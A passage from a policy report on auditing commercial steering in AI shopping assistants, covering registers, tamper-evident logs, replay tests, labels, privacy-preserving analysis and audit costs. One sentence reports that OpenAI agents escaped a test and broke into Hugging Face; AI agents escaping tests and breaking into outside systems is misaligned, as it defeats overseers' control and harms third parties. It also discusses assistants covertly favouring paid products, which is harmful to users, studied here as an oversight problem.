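The register would list any training data that a seller supplied or paid for, and any instruction telling raters to prefer certain products or shops. It would also list every commercial result that counts towards a reward, the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. A reward for completed purchases would belong there even if it named no brand, because it could favour whichever shop had the quickest checkout. The register would also include any decision to release one version of a model over another because conversations with that version brought in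 more advertising.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a single ledger that could hold such entries. It would record events from fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), deployment and monitoring, and any later change to the ledger would leave a trace. A prototype written in Python suggests that developers could add it to their existing tools with modest effort. The paper leaves the minimum contents to future "audit profiles" for each sector. A consumer regulator could write a profile for shopping advice that makes recording commercial aims compulsory.

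The register would contain only aims that somebody wrote down. A preference that arose by accident would have no entry, and a dishonest provider could omit a preference it had planned. But the people who prepare data, instruct raters and set rewards also leave emails and files, which a regulator could compare with the register.

### Protecting records from later changes

A provider that controls its own log could edit it after a complaint. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this for chat transcripts. For each question and answer, the system computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one letter. Each fingerprint also depends on the previous one, and the user and the provider both sign a combined fingerprint of the whole account, so neither can rewrite an old answer without the change showing. Users can still delete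 a conversation, but the system keeps proof that it existed.

In a prototype, the security data added 0.9% to the size of a record with 21 KB of text, and the cryptographic steps took a few milliseconds at most. Browsers already use public logs to detect tampering with websites' security certificates, but Xing and colleagues point out that such logs don't suit private conversations.

A user can't sign operator instructions or ranking scores that they have never seen. A provider could extend the design by sending the user a fingerprint of the hidden record along with the answer. If the user later complained, an auditor would compute the fingerprint of the record that the provider produced and compare the two. (The provider would have to mix a secret random number into the record first. Otherwise a curious user could guess a short entry, such as a commission of 8%, and test each guess against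 the fingerprint.)

These measures protect only what the provider recorded at the time. If the provider left out the commission from the start, the false record would still pass every check.

### Replaying the dishwasher question

Replay can measure how the recorded commercial inputs affected an answer. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an auditor loads the same model version, instructions, memory and saved search results that produced the dishwasher answer. Because answers vary, the auditor runs the request 200 times, and brand A comes first 92 times, or 46%. The auditor then removes the line about partner brands, the bonus in the product search and the paid item in the shop's results, and changes nothing else. In another 200 runs, brand A comes first 42 times, or 21%.

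The commercial inputs have therefore raised brand A's share of first places by 25 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives the uncertainty due to chance:

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 200 + 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.25 ± 0.09

The interval runs from about 16 to 34 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. If the commercial inputs never move brand A out of first place, they account for 25 of every 46 answers that put it first, though the auditor can't tell which ones.

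To find out which input mattered, the auditor can remove inputs one at a time. Suppose brand A's share falls from 46% to 28% without the search bonus, but only to 40% without the line about partner brands. With 200 runs of each version, the 18-point drop is clear, but the six-point drop could be chance, because its confidence interval runs from about −4 to 16 points. Reliably detecting a real six-point effect would take roughly 1,100 runs of each version.

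To remove the paid item accurately, the auditor needs to know what the shop's software would have returned without the payment, and that software may belong to another company. Deleting the item leaves a shorter list, which only approximates that result.

The auditor should also check that the replay behaves like the live service before trusting the comparison. Test accounts with the same history could ask the live assistant the same question. If brand A came first in 60% of the live answers but only 46% of the replays, the record would probably be missing an input that affects the answers, which could be a commission the provider never recorded.

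An auditor can learn little about an assistant by replaying one question. Wen and colleagues compared 30 questions with rephrased versions on seven OpenAI and Gemini models. With the Gemini models, every rephrasing changed the set of websites cited. Some of the citations would probably have changed even with the same wording, but an auditor would still need to replay many questions in several wordings.

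### What replay misses

The most serious gap is that the replay can't measure steering in the model's weights, because both sets of runs use the same weights. Suppose training had already raised brand A's share of first places from 10% to 21%. The replay would still show a shift of 25 points, although the full commercial effect was 36. To measure the missing 11 points, the provider would have to repeat the training without the commercial aim. Using a copy of the model saved before the training wouldn't isolate the effect, because that copy would differ in other ways too.

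A rule that required logs of everything except training could push commercial steering into training, where auditors have the most difficulty finding it. A provider that had to declare each ranking bonus in its product search could get a similar result by rewarding the model during training for recommending profitable products.

Replay also misses the influence of a doctored web page if nobody has recognised it as doctored, because the auditor will leave the page in both sets of runs. It could miss an advantage given to the provider's own shop in the same way, if the provider recorded that advantage as ordinary relevance. The provider should therefore log every ranking adjustment and let the auditor decide which are commercial.

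Long conversations are also hard to replay because what the customer says can depend on what the assistant said before. With the commercial inputs removed, the assistant might ask how much repair costs matter, but the record contains only the customer's reply to the original message. Another model could play the customer, though the result would depend on how realistically it did so. Replays also can't show whether months of advice have changed what a customer wants.

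### Who would see what

A full record would contain a customer's conversation, a seller's contract terms and part of the provider's ranking method, so few people should see all of it. The DSA already provides for most of the roles needed.

| Who | What they would see | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| User | identifier, memory used, a plain notice of any payment or own-brand preference among the inputs | whether a commercial interest was involved in this answer |
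| Anyone, through a public library | paid items, payers, dates, matching criteria, people reached, summaries of replays and of the training register | who pays, and for which kinds of question |
| Vetted researcher | replays of invented questions, totals from real conversations | how large the effects are, and whom they affect |
| Auditor | a random sample of full records in a secure room, ranking code, contracts | whether the records are true and complete |
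| Regulator | all records, contracts and training files on demand, with the power to order a replay | whether the provider broke the law |

### Notices for users

Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools attach a standard annotation to each paid item to make sure that users see a label. The annotation would mark the item as sponsored and give the advertiser, the reason for selecting it, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The app could display these facts beside the item regardless of what the model wrote.

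The researchers looked for five kinds of information in each ad. Ads that used structured data fields gave 3.0 of the five on average, compared with 1.2 for ads marked only within running text. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted, since a structured field by definition separates an ad from ordinary results.

The tool's operator would fill in the annotation, so it would again depend on people declaring their own payments. Apps could catch some false declarations by looking for affiliate codes in the links, but they would miss payments that don't show up in links. The annotation also works better for a list of products than for a paragraph that blends five machines into general advice about noise.

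Wen and colleagues propose labeling answers that rest on sources with commercial ties. To limit false alarms, only fairly clear signals would trigger the label, such as an affiliate code or a web page's own "sponsored" marking. The signal would have to come from a source that the model received or that the answer cites for an important claim. Providers would adjust the trigger using examples already known to need the label or not, publish its error rates, and test different wordings of the label on users.

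Some researchers doubt that such labels can work, because a sensitive trigger flags too much, a strict one misses too much, and any label may make readers distrust accurate sources. Wen and colleagues prefer a strict trigger, with a note that a commercial tie does not make a source wrong, but this trigger could miss a great deal. In Pouryousef and colleagues' sample, 41.7% of the ad links had an affiliate code and 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, so these two signals together would have caught at most 51%. Such a trigger also mainly catches sellers who mark their promotion openly. For deals the provider has made, a label based on its own payment records would be more reliable.

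Wen and colleagues also suggest a button that shows evidence from a separately constructed search. This might help someone buying a dishwasher more than a label would, because it could show machines that the original search left out, as long as the same commercial bonus did not affect both searches.

### Studying private conversations

Vetted researchers could do much of their work without seeing any real conversations. They could write their own questions, invent customers with different incomes and families, and ask the provider to replay each question with and without commercial inputs. This puts nobody's privacy at risk, but it could miss steering that affects only the kinds of customers the researchers did not think to invent.

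Auditors could use summaries of real conversations to decide where to look. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions run their own studies of how people use Claude. The institutions worked with Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio, in which language models strip out personal details, group similar conversations and summarise each group. The runs for Stanford and Oxford each covered about 250,000 Claude conversations. The run for METR, which evaluates AI models, covered about 250,000 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

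An audit of commercial steering would need different terms from the pilot's. According to Anthropic, the company paid for the runs and reviewed every group of results by hand before sharing it. This review protects users, but it would also let a provider under investigation withhold unfavorable results. The pilot also excluded business customers and companies that use Claude through the API. A kitchen retailer that pays to use a model on its own website would be such a customer, so the study could not have covered the retailer's chats or its operator instructions.

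Researchers also dispute how well the tool protects privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio using invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations, and what they extracted was almost always correct. Outside testers hired for Anthropic's pilot could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that those testers did not consider attackers with links to the participating researchers, and they want formal guarantees instead of layers of filters.

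*Urania* (2025) provides a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which uses random noise to ensure that the published summaries would be nearly as likely if any one person's data were missing. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applied the method to real conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana to create or edit images. The researchers could not view individual images or chats. An auditor could use the same method to learn that many people mention a baby before asking about dishwashers, but the noise might hide a pattern that affected only a few dozen people.

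Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones also protects transcripts from Google's own staff. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a small language model that sorts the transcripts by topic inside a sealed part of a server's processor. Only totals with added noise leave it. The code is public, and outsiders can verify that the server runs it. The privacy setting is ε = 1, which means roughly that one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7.

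A regulator could use a similar sealed system to analyze answer records. Software inside it would check whether the product recommended first in each answer also paid the highest commission, and the regulator would receive only the totals. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known weaknesses. It also proves only which program processed the records it received, so a provider could still withhold others.

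Keeping detailed records conflicts with the usual privacy advice to keep as little as possible. Snyder wants companies to use the least specific information that makes an ad relevant, and to limit how long they keep advertising topics. A provider could reduce the conflict by keeping each record's payments, scores and product lists for a year, as ad libraries do with their entries, and deleting most conversations much sooner.

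A US bill would restrict access much more sharply. The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), introduced in the House by Representative Foushee, would stop government bodies from compelling providers to hand over chat logs without the kind of court warrant required for a wiretap. The bill counts the assistant's answers as part of the log, so a consumer authority that suspected steering could have trouble obtaining them. The restriction does not mention contracts, payments or ranking code.

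The bill would also help auditors by giving users a downloadable, machine-readable copy of their chat logs, which they could pass to researchers. It would forbid providers from using chat logs to choose ads. It will lapse unless the current Congress passes it before the new one meets in January 2027.

### Trade secrets and terms of access

Providers will also want to protect their trade secrets. The EU courts made Amazon publish its ads even though it raised the same concern, but a complete ranking method is more sensitive than a list of ads. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary query access can help outsiders copy a model or extract its training data.

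Replay limits what the auditor has to see, because the provider can keep the weights on its own machines and give the auditor the answers and a list of what differed between the runs. To make sure the provider has not substituted another model, the auditor would have to compare the fingerprint of the weights used in the replay with that of the model customers use.

Wen and colleagues suggest that auditors adapt regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the AI Act already requires EU countries to set up. There, a provider could allow a controlled number of queries and report which websites its search may use, without revealing how it ranks them.

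The terms of access limit what an outside auditor can find. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Under such terms, an auditor of commercial steering could not run any replays. The law would have to give auditors the right to choose the questions and run the model, because a provider under suspicion has little reason to grant it.

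### What it would cost

Storage need not be expensive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assistant gives a billion answers a day and each full record takes 50 KB. Keeping every record would take 50 terabytes a day, while a random sample of one in a thousand would take 50 gigabytes and still contain a million records. But investigating a complaint about a particular answer requires the record of that answer, so the provider could keep every record for a few weeks and only the sample after that.

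If an answer costs one cent to generate, the 400 runs in the dishwasher replay would cost $4, and the same test on 1,000 questions would cost $4,000. Wen and colleagues estimate that an outside study using the companies' public APIs costs roughly $50 to $300. Staff and engineering would probably cost much more than computing, because the provider would have to keep old models and product databases working. Someone running one small shopping tool could not reasonably do all this, but could fill in an annotation for each paid item.

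### Looking for missing records

Test campaigns can reveal missing records, which X's auditor could not have found by checking existing entries. The auditor can buy ads, join an affiliate programme at a known commission, or pay for a better position in a product search, and then look for each payment in the answer records and the public library. A missing or wrong entry is then a definite fault. If 300 test items all have correct entries, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of comparable items lack one. (When a test finds no faults, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items.)

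A provider might recognise an auditor's account and take special care with its entries. Auditors could make their accounts harder to recognise by working through ordinary shops and advertising agencies. They would also need a right to be verified quickly as advertisers, since X left researchers waiting for months.

Volunteer panels could reveal a private deal with a large manufacturer, which test campaigns can't do because nobody will offer the auditor such a deal. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the US digital-rights organisation CDT, recommended that AI companies build tools that let users donate their usage data to researchers. If every answer had an identifier, a volunteer could donate the identifier along with the text, and an auditor could use it to look up the hidden record. A missing record, or one whose text differed from what the volunteer saw, would be a fault. Volunteers are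 rarely typical users, so a panel is more reliable for detecting that records are missing than for estimating how many.

Neither method would reliably expose a provider that favours its own shop, because no outsider pays for the advantage. The auditor would have to compare the adjustments in the log with the ranking code the assistant runs.

### Voluntary rules

The advertising industry could act sooner than lawmakers, and outside the EU. Members of Snyder's organisation, the NAI, including OpenAI's partners Criteo, Kargo and Adobe, agree to follow a set of privacy principles and have their privacy practices reviewed every year. But these reviews cover how advertising companies handle personal data, not what an assistant recommends.

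Snyder calls for a "verifiable separation" but does not propose a log or an outside test. A provider could supply both voluntarily. It could publish a list of what it records about each answer and let an independent group choose several hundred shopping questions, replay them without commercial inputs and publish the results.
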